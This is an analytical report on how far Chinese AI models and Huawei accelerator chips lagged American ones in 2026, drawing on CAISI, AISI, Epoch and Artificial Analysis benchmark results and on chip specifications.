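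The estimate of eight months comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro performing about as well on CAISI's tests as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's successive best models, and the American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. The lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning.

CAISI took several precautions to make its result more reliable. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the model on its own rented servers, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked this setup by reproducing the score DeepSeek had reported on a science test. On each agentic benchmark, all the models ran with the same basic agent software and the same limit on how much text they could use. CAISI also fixed its tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well.

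### Public tests, private tests and contamination

CAISI also calculated the gap implied by DeepSeek's own published scores, which was much shorter. On those tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier.

A likely cause of such differences is contamination. Anyone can download a public benchmark, and its questions, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data for a company's next model, though the company may not intend it. A company can also train on problems chosen because they resemble the test, which breaks no rule but raises the score faster than the underlying ability. Neither can raise the score on a private test, because the developer has never seen it.

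CAISI's software results look at first like a textbook case. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bugs for models to fix, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. A 7-point gap becomes a 34-point gap when nobody has been able to practise. The results for other models complicate this story. The figures below combine CAISI's May evaluation with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July. (Z.ai is the name Zhipu AI now uses.)

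| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls just as far between the two tests as the Chinese models do. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and loses to it by 17 points on the private one. Contamination could fully explain these results only if it affected American models about as much as Chinese ones. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and spreads the models out, while SWE-Bench Verified bunches them near the top. The tests may also reward different skills, since fixing one bug is a shorter job than porting an entire program. The drop from 74% to 44% is good evidence that SWE-Bench Verified understates the distance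 between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, but weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

Comparing many public and private tests gives better evidence on contamination. Shortly before the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appeared, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports his analysis and applies it to GLM-5.2, which was about seven months behind on WeirdML and a full year behind on SimpleBench, a private test of common sense that uses trick questions. But GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on a new exam of office work from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The exam was released on 19 June 2026, after GLM-5.2 was out, so the model could not have been trained for it.

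Ihle suspects that Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without realising it. Like other labs, they have a commercial motive to do so. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about Zhipu AI's next model, says that scores on well-known rankings directly affect the share price of companies like Zhipu AI, which went public in January 2026. But it also calls subtle tuning to benchmarks "the industry standard across a remarkable number of labs", and describes companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. The effect on the measured gap therefore depends on how much more the Chinese labs do this than the American ones. Ihle's figures suggest that this made a difference of about four months in the first half of 2026.

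Epoch warns that its four-month estimate for open-weight models probably understates the true gap, because those models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs sometimes hold back their best work. The gap can also look too large when new models have too few benchmark results to receive a score. Epoch thought this was happening in October 2025 with open-weight models such as MiniMax-M2.

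### GLM-5.2: two governments, two estimates

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed in its July assessment. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities like those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. On CAISI's separate cybersecurity index, it performed like Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, four months before GLM-5.2.

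CAISI's estimate of China's lag fell from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that improvement probably comes from changes in its tests. The May suite gave a fifth of its weight to abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 badly on puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private. The July suite dropped abstract reasoning and added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test in which the model has to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. On most of the tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 did only slightly better than V4 Pro, and on PortBench it did slightly worse.

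GLM-5.2 is four months behind in cybersecurity, even though it earned only 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap in time is short because both American models came out in April, after Opus 4.6, and brought an unusually large jump in ability. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models for these tests, to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get more restricted models, so the American lead they see in this field is smaller than the scores show.

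The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, on its own tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. The lower end of the newer range comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty from technical novice to expert. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

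The upper end comes from tests on simulated company networks, which a model has to break into from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", involves 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cybersecurity frontier when Anthropic released it. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and because a model may get stuck because it handles long tasks poorly, not because it lacks hacking skill.

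AISI stresses that neither result shows much about other abilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general capabilities between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months, but takes that range from outside data, so it does not add a new measurement to those of Epoch and CAISI. AISI also thinks its cybersecurity tests slightly underrate the open-weight models, since its staff made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

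### Can an interested party keep score?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls on chips and has used CAISI's results to promote American AI. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that "American AI dominates". The announcement also describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. A Chinese developer could fairly object that CAISI is part of a rival government and has tests that nobody else can run. For example, CAISI wrote PortBench, keeps its tasks secret and, as of May 2026, had not published a detailed description of it.

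Excluding the private tests is one way to test the objection. Without them, much of the May gap remains, but in fewer areas. DeepSeek V4 Pro still trails by 39 points on the hacking challenges, which are public, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. It trails by 5 to 7 points in science and on SWE-Bench Verified, and by no more than 3 in mathematics. Private tests therefore account for only part of the gap, but they provide all the evidence on abstract reasoning and the clearest evidence on software. Someone who distrusted them would have reason to put the overall gap below eight months.

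CAISI has passed up easy opportunities to make Chinese models look bad, which counts in its favour. It published the results in mathematics, where DeepSeek nearly equals the best American model. In May it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although its first study, seven months earlier, had found DeepSeek's models more expensive. When it tested GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from Zhipu AI that raised the model's scores by 5 to 10 percent.

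Measurements from outside CAISI also give similar results. AISI used different private tasks and picked the same American model as CAISI, Opus 4.6, as the nearest match for GLM-5.2's hacking skills. AISI is not fully independent of CAISI, because it belongs to an allied government and the two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ihle works for neither institute, and the gap of eight to ten months he found on private tests is, if anything, larger than CAISI's eight. Epoch's average gap of seven months comes from a public method and from benchmarks that CAISI did not choose for it.

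That agreement supports a gap of between half a year and most of a year on hard, unfamiliar tasks in the first half of 2026. It cannot show that CAISI has the right mix of fields or that PortBench is a fair test of software engineering. The promised description of PortBench would help readers judge whether the test is fair. Publishing the PortBench tasks, once CAISI has replaced them, would help more, because DeepSeek could then run them too.

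## Why estimates of the model gap disagree

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Over the next few weeks, people who follow the field closely put it anywhere from zero to 11 months behind the best American models, although most of them were working from the same few test results. They disagreed about which tests to count, which American models to compare K3 with, and how to convert a difference in scores into time.

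### Kimi K3: two sets of results

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers a model learns in training, which made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, scored higher. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and Sol for seven. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, scored 56, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

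Kimi K3 did even better on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. It ranked first for front-end code (code for the part of a website that visitors see), ahead of Fable 5 and Sol, and beat Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*.

Two days after the launch, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes its main claim, that the familiar lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". In a Washington Post article carried by The Nightly (2026), Fedasiuk said that if Chinese models kept improving, the two countries would compete more over deploying frontier AI than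 over building it. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, put the gap at "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days".

Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" is consistent with the Artificial Analysis scores. Kimi K3 scored 57, between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index. But a difference of a point or two in the scores changes the estimated lag a lot. Artificial Analysis also considered Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which came out in April. Treating those two models as equals gives a lag of nearly three months, and so does fitting a trend line to each country's best models.

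But a week after the launch, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published results that put Kimi K3 well behind the best American models on two cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The first was ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser that CAISI had also given GLM-5.2. A model earns credit for each step from triggering a flaw to running its own code on the target machine. Kimi K3 never completed that last step, while the best American models completed it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the American models 76%. In the second test, a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while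 the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based its overall cybersecurity rating on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. These factors don't come close to explaining the difference between 0 and 20.

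The assessment does not give the lag in months, but Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, read it as about six. Earlier results allow a rough check, and six is a fair middle reading of them. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and CAISI had found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, which suggests Kimi K3 was at most about five months behind. AISI's network tests had matched GLM-5.2 with an older model, Opus 4.5, which suggests a lag of up to eight months.

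By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models in two months. Ranking by model exaggerates the fall, because one company can hold several places. Ranked by company, Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, fell from third to fifth and was still ahead of Google.

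### Percentages and months

Several widely quoted figures for the gap are percentages. They disagree with the estimates in months and with each other:

| Figure from | Date | Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Arena | not given | not given | 2.7% |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 60 | 57 | 5% |
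| Bloomberg Intelligence | early October 2026 | LiveBench | 83.4 | 81.1 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | late November 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 65 | 47 | 28% |

Stanford's figure is a percentage of an Arena score, which means very little because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. If the leader had a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any votes, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. The percentage is therefore a poor basis for *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race* (Wilkins, 2026), which takes it as a sign that America's lead is nearly gone.

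Arena votes also measure what people like, usually in short exchanges. By that measure, Stanford found that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. No Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index. Both findings can be right, because a voter asking for an email or a summary may not notice that one model is much better at research mathematics.

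Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap with LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The gap was 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figures, concluded that DeepSeek's model delivered "comparable performance" to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

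When models score above 80% on a test, its ceiling can hide much of the difference in their ability. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are 2.7 times another's, which is one unit on CAISI's underlying scale. By CAISI's formula, the stronger model would score 62% and the weaker 38% on a test of medium difficulty, but 98% and 95% on a test that both find easy. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 3, though the difference in ability is the same. Very hard tests also shrink the gap, with scores of about 5% and 2%.

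In mathematics, the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on CAISI's competition problems, where both scored above 95%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, according to scaling01. Top scores on FrontierMath are now also close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released around the start of September, scored 98% on the hardest tier.

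Benchmarking firms respond by replacing their tests, which changes every score. When Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in January 2026, top scores fell from 73 to 50, VentureBeat reported. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. By the next version, 4.3, Kimi K3's score had fallen from 57 to 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 59 to 47, although neither model had got worse, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

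Version 5 was in use by 1 November, when Raschka (2026) added its scores to a public gallery of models. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and Artificial Analysis cut one of the science tests from 70 problems to the 40 hardest. Harder questions put the leading models back in the middle of the curve, where differences in ability produce large differences in points.

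The gap widened from 3 points in July to 18 in November because the tests changed and American companies released new models after July. The test revisions before version 5 probably contributed little, because Kimi K3 and Sol were 2 points apart in July and only 3 apart under version 4.3. The tests' effect therefore probably came mostly from the harder questions in version 5. Converting the 18 points into months would require the version 5 scores of American models from earlier in the year, to find the one that the best Chinese model equalled.

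The two autumn figures, 3% and 28%, are compatible because LiveBench compares models on questions that the best of them mostly get right, while the new Artificial Analysis index uses questions that those models often get wrong.

### Which skills count

Kimi K3's lag behind the United States depends heavily on the skill in question.

| What the test covers | Nearest American models | Kimi K3's lag |
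|---|---|---|
| Front-end web code (Arena) | none ahead | none |
| Office work, agent tasks and coding, mostly (Artificial Analysis, July) | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| General ability (Epoch's index, estimated by scaling01) | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Hacking (UK AISI and CAISI) | not matched in the assessment | about 6 months, on McGuire's reading |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | still behind GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 months |

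The gap is smallest in coding. Besides web pages, Kimi K3 equalled Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. An index that gives more weight to coding therefore shows a shorter lag. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, a month after Artificial Analysis gave agent tasks more weight. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish for Kimi K3, 12 tested agents, 12 vision and eight coding, and none tested hacking. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

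The Decoder offers distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a reason for Kimi K3's uneven profile. American officials accuse Moonshot of training the model on answers from Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain plenty of code and office work but very little about attacking software. Kimi K3's results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that Moonshot concentrated on what paying customers want. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

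Even in coding, benchmarks may make Kimi K3 look closer to US models than it is in use. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, tried it on agent-based coding and judged it equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it 3.5 to 6.5 months behind. In the newsletter review *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that testers had run it at maximum effort, which uses far more text than Fable 5 or Sol typically needs.

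Artificial Analysis's later figures support that complaint. Under version 4.3, Kimi K3 needed its maximum setting to score 44, at a cost of $2.00 a task. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 44 one setting below its maximum, for $1.18 a task, and produced text nearly twice as fast. In July, on easier tests, Kimi K3 had been slightly cheaper. Comparing scores alone leaves out these differences in cost and speed, which matter more for a country short of chips.

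### Release dates

Every estimate in months so far counts from a model's release date. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch on 7 April. It was still not available to the public in mid-July, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The public got Fable 5 on 9 June. On scaling01's estimates the two models are about equally capable (161 and 160 on Epoch's index), so a count based on public releases would date this level of ability 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first had it.

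Some of the delay comes from safety testing. American laboratories test for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the true gap. Semafor reported that the US government was also asking companies to hold back new models for a month while it checked them for national security risks.

The gap between finished models equals the gap between releases plus the American release delay minus the Chinese one. If American companies typically waited three months to release a finished model and Chinese companies waited one, a five-month gap between releases would mean a seven-month gap between finished models. The relevant American delay is for the older models that Kimi K3 matched, from February and March, which may not have been held as long as Mythos Preview. A correction of one or two months seems plausible, but no one has measured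 it.

A given delay takes up a larger share of a shorter lead. The newsletter mtslive, in *Moonshot's Red Queen*, argues that restricting access for two months, to give defenders time to fix security holes, made sense while open models were at least six months behind. Two months is a third of a six-month lead and two-thirds of a three-month lead.

### The best public model or the best model

Even people who agree on the dates can disagree about which American model to use for comparison. Public rankings leave out Mythos Preview because outsiders cannot test it in the ordinary way. On 16 July, the best public model was Fable 5, 3 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the best model in existence may have been much stronger. scaling01 presumed that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6 and that Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1.

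Both models were out by early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32% in July. If OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in July, the gap in hacking ability between the two countries' best systems was far larger than the already large gap the institutes measured.

An unreleased model does not necessarily change the backward-looking gap, though. Mythos Preview was already well past Kimi K3's level, so adding it to the comparison leaves scaling01's estimate at 4.4 to 5.3 months. It does change the forward-looking gap, which scaling01 estimates at 11 months, because Chinese companies now have a higher level to reach.

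The right comparison depends on what the reader needs to know. A business can only choose among the models available to buy, and in July it had good reason to regard Kimi K3 as nearly level with the best US ones. A defence ministry worried about hacking needs to know about the best systems, whether or not they are for sale, including those with their safeguards turned off.

### Under three months, or more than nine

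Kimi K3's results on two private tests are better evidence for a gap of under three months than its Arena wins, because Moonshot could not have trained on the tests' questions. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office projects, Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 and ahead of Sol. It came first, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, in which a model completes tasks across several business programs and whose questions Artificial Analysis keeps private. Together with its index score of 57, these results suggest that the best Chinese model in July was about as good at work companies pay for as American models had been in May or June.

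The 0 out of 41 on ExploitBench and the FrontierMath result are evidence against this view. Its defenders can say that Moonshot did not pursue these narrow skills, or that American filters kept them out of its training data. That may well be true, but then the gap is short only for some skills. Epoch's index is also evidence against the view, because it covers many fields and gives a gap of more than four months. The fall to ninth place is less of a problem, because a follower two months behind will be overtaken often. The 18-point gap in November is harder to dismiss, since Kimi K3 had been close to Sol even on the earlier harder versions of the index.

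The belief that China has caught up persists despite a good deal of contrary evidence. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that people believe China's models are level with American ones because they also consider its electricity supply, engineers and data, although a year of evaluations had consistently shown the models to be behind.

A case for a gap of more than nine months would start from the private tests of early 2026, on which Ihle found Chinese models eight to ten months behind. One or two months of extra American delay would bring that to nine or more, and unreleased models make the gap to the real frontier longer still. The 11-month forward estimate by scaling01 also supports a longer gap. The November scores fit too, as does Ahmed's estimate that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind.

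The main evidence against this view is Kimi K3's results on AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA. A model nine months behind should not come first or second on questions its makers never saw. The joint cybersecurity tests are also evidence against it. They covered Kimi K3's weakest known area apart from mathematics, and the American models were unrestricted, yet McGuire still put the gap at about six months. Adding the 11-month estimate to a backward-looking gap, or to the delays before release, would also count some of the same months twice, because that estimate is a forecast counted from an American launch in April.

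Most estimates for July 2026 that covered a broad range of skills fell between those two positions. Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. thezvi guessed six months and thought the gap was at least four. These estimates agree reasonably well with the 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, and allowing for unequal release delays would move them towards the upper end.

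The gap had probably grown by the end of November. Kimi K3 matched American models from February and early March, so if no Chinese company had improved on it, the lag would have reached about nine months by 27 November, the day Ahmed's article appeared. But Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek had followed in September with V4.1 Flash, the highest-placed Chinese model on LiveBench since R1. If either model surpassed Kimi K3 in general ability, the lag would be shorter than nine months.

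## AI accelerator chips: the gap in design and performance

Chipmakers publish the specifications of their products, so comparing accelerators takes far less statistical work than comparing AI models. But several specifications matter, and a Chinese chip can be four years behind Nvidia on one and level on another. As a result, estimates based on the same chip can put the gap at either two years or five.

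### What makes an accelerator good

AI models run on multiplication and addition, and the basic measure of an accelerator is how many of these operations it performs per second. The usual unit is the petaflop, a thousand trillion operations per second; a teraflop is a thousandth of that. The rate depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Developers long trained models with 16-bit numbers (FP16 and BF16). They now do much of the work with 8 bits (FP8) and often run finished models with 4 (FP4). Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory a model needs, but reduces accuracy somewhat.

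Comparisons across precisions therefore mean little. In March 2026 Huawei said that its new Atlas 350 card was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's weakened H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, Huawei was counting FP4 operations, which the H20 does not support natively. Many of Nvidia's headline figures also need correcting because they assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Ordinary "dense" work runs at half the rate. Nvidia lists 3,958 teraflops at FP8 for the H100, or 1,979 for dense work. Every Nvidia figure below is for dense work.

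Memory speed matters as much as arithmetic speed when a model writes text. The chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new word or piece of a word. If it must read 100 gigabytes each time, memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second limits it to 40 words a second, however fast its arithmetic. One reading can serve many users at once, but each still has to wait for it. When the chip reads a user's prompt, a stage called prefill, it can process all the words together, so it needs a lot of arithmetic and less memory speed.

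Huawei sells its current chip in two versions, with different memory for different tasks, as its executive Eric Xu (2025) explained when he announced them in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The Ascend 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and handles prefill and recommendation systems. The 950DT has faster memory for writing answers and for training.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. Energy per calculation matters too, because a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity. Software determines how much of the hardware's speed a developer gets. Most AI developers write for CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia has built over nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

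### Huawei's roadmap beside Nvidia's

Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips in September 2025 and revised it a year later. The Huawei figures below come from the revised plan, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Most of the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's product pages.

| Chip | On sale or due | FP8 (petaflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
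|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | late 2022 | 2.0 | not supported | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | Q2 2024 | 2.0 | not supported | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | late 2024 | 5 | 10 | 186 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Q1 2025 | not supported (0.78 at BF16) | not supported | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
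| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 8 |

Huawei has kept to this roadmap so far. It launched the 950PR on time, and in September 2026 it moved the 960DT forward from the last quarter of 2027 to the first. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) puts the 960PR in the third quarter of that year. Huawei also changed the planned speed of the Ascend 970 from 4 petaflops at FP8 and 8 at FP4 to 3.6 and 14. It is focusing on low-precision arithmetic, which mainly speeds up the running of finished models. Nvidia has revised its specifications too. Its January 2026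 presentation of Rubin implied a memory speed of about 22 terabytes a second for each chip, and it now lists 19.2.

### The gap, measure by measure

The Ascend 950DT is the chip Huawei offers for training at the end of 2026. The table gives its backward-looking gap on each measure.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | First Nvidia chip to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 1 petaflop | H100, late 2022 | 4 years |
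| FP4 arithmetic | 2 petaflops | Blackwell, late 2024 | 2 years |
| Memory size | 144 GB | Blackwell, late 2024 | 2 years |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | H200, spring 2024 | 2.5 years |
| Links between chips | 2.0 TB/s | Rubin, late 2026 | none |

Two of these entries understate Huawei's lag. The H200 has only 3 gigabytes less memory than the 950DT, so the gap in memory size is closer to two and a half years. The FP4 gap is short because Nvidia had no FP4 chip before Blackwell, but an H100 can run a 4-bit model using its 8-bit arithmetic at 1.98 petaflops, nearly the 950DT's speed. By that measure, Huawei is four years behind at FP4 too.

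The gap in computing speed has grown. Huawei's 910C, released in early 2025, was slightly slower at BF16 than the H100, which was then just over two years old. Tom's Hardware judged that the 910C would have been competitive in 2023. Huawei's 950 series has new number formats and faster links, and the DT version also has faster memory. But the 950DT is slower than the 910C at BF16, reaching roughly 0.55 petaflops by Huawei's figures.

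Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years and each is a large jump, so a small difference in a specification can change the measured gap by years. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will match the H100's FP8 speed in early 2027, more than four years after the H100 went on sale. But the 960DT's 2.0 petaflops is slightly more than the H100's 1.98, and Nvidia did not pass 2.0 until Blackwell. The strict formula for the backward-looking gap therefore counts from Blackwell, which will put Huawei little more than two years behind. The 960DT's memory will be faster than Blackwell's and slower only than Rubin's.

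The gap is longer when measured by how long Huawei will need to match Nvidia's Rubin. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, will have less than half of Rubin's speed at FP8. If Huawei kept doubling that speed every year, it would pass Rubin in 2031, four to five years from now. Huawei expects to pass Rubin in memory speed in 2029, with twice Rubin's figure. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, notes that Nvidia will be selling newer generations by then.

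The Atlas 350 is also less energy-efficient than Nvidia's chips. It uses 600 watts to deliver 1.56 petaflops at FP4, or 2.6 teraflops per watt. The H100 delivers 2.8 teraflops per watt at FP8, which uses numbers twice as long, so the Atlas 350 is more than three years behind in efficiency. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that a Blackwell Ultra chip draws 1,400 watts and delivers 15 petaflops at FP4, about four times as much per watt as the Atlas 350.

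### CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into one machine. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's first large system of this kind, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. In the 16-bit BF16 format, each Ascend chip runs at 0.78 petaflops and each Blackwell chip at 2.5, for totals of 300 petaflops for Huawei's system and 180 for Nvidia's. Huawei gets 1.7 times the total speed by using 5.3 times as many chips, each less than a third as fast. Its system also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

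Both totals agree with the companies' own figures. Xu gave 300 petaflops for the Huawei system, and Nvidia lists 360 for its rack with sparsity, or 180 without. The power figures are SemiAnalysis's estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces a table from the analysis that lists 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's, which is 3.9 times the power and 2.3 times the energy per calculation. The text of the analysis gives these ratios as 4.1 and 2.5. A difference of about 6 percent in the estimated power of either machine would explain the discrepancy, which does not affect the conclusion. Patel and colleagues called Huawei "a generation behind in chips" but its way of linking them arguably a generation ahead.

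Huawei's newest system is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which the company says can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Nvidia's newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, full size | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8,192 | 72 |
| Cabinets | 160 | 1 |
| FP8 speed | about 8,000 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| FP4 speed | about 16,000 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
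| Memory on the accelerators | about 1,150 TB | 20.7 TB |

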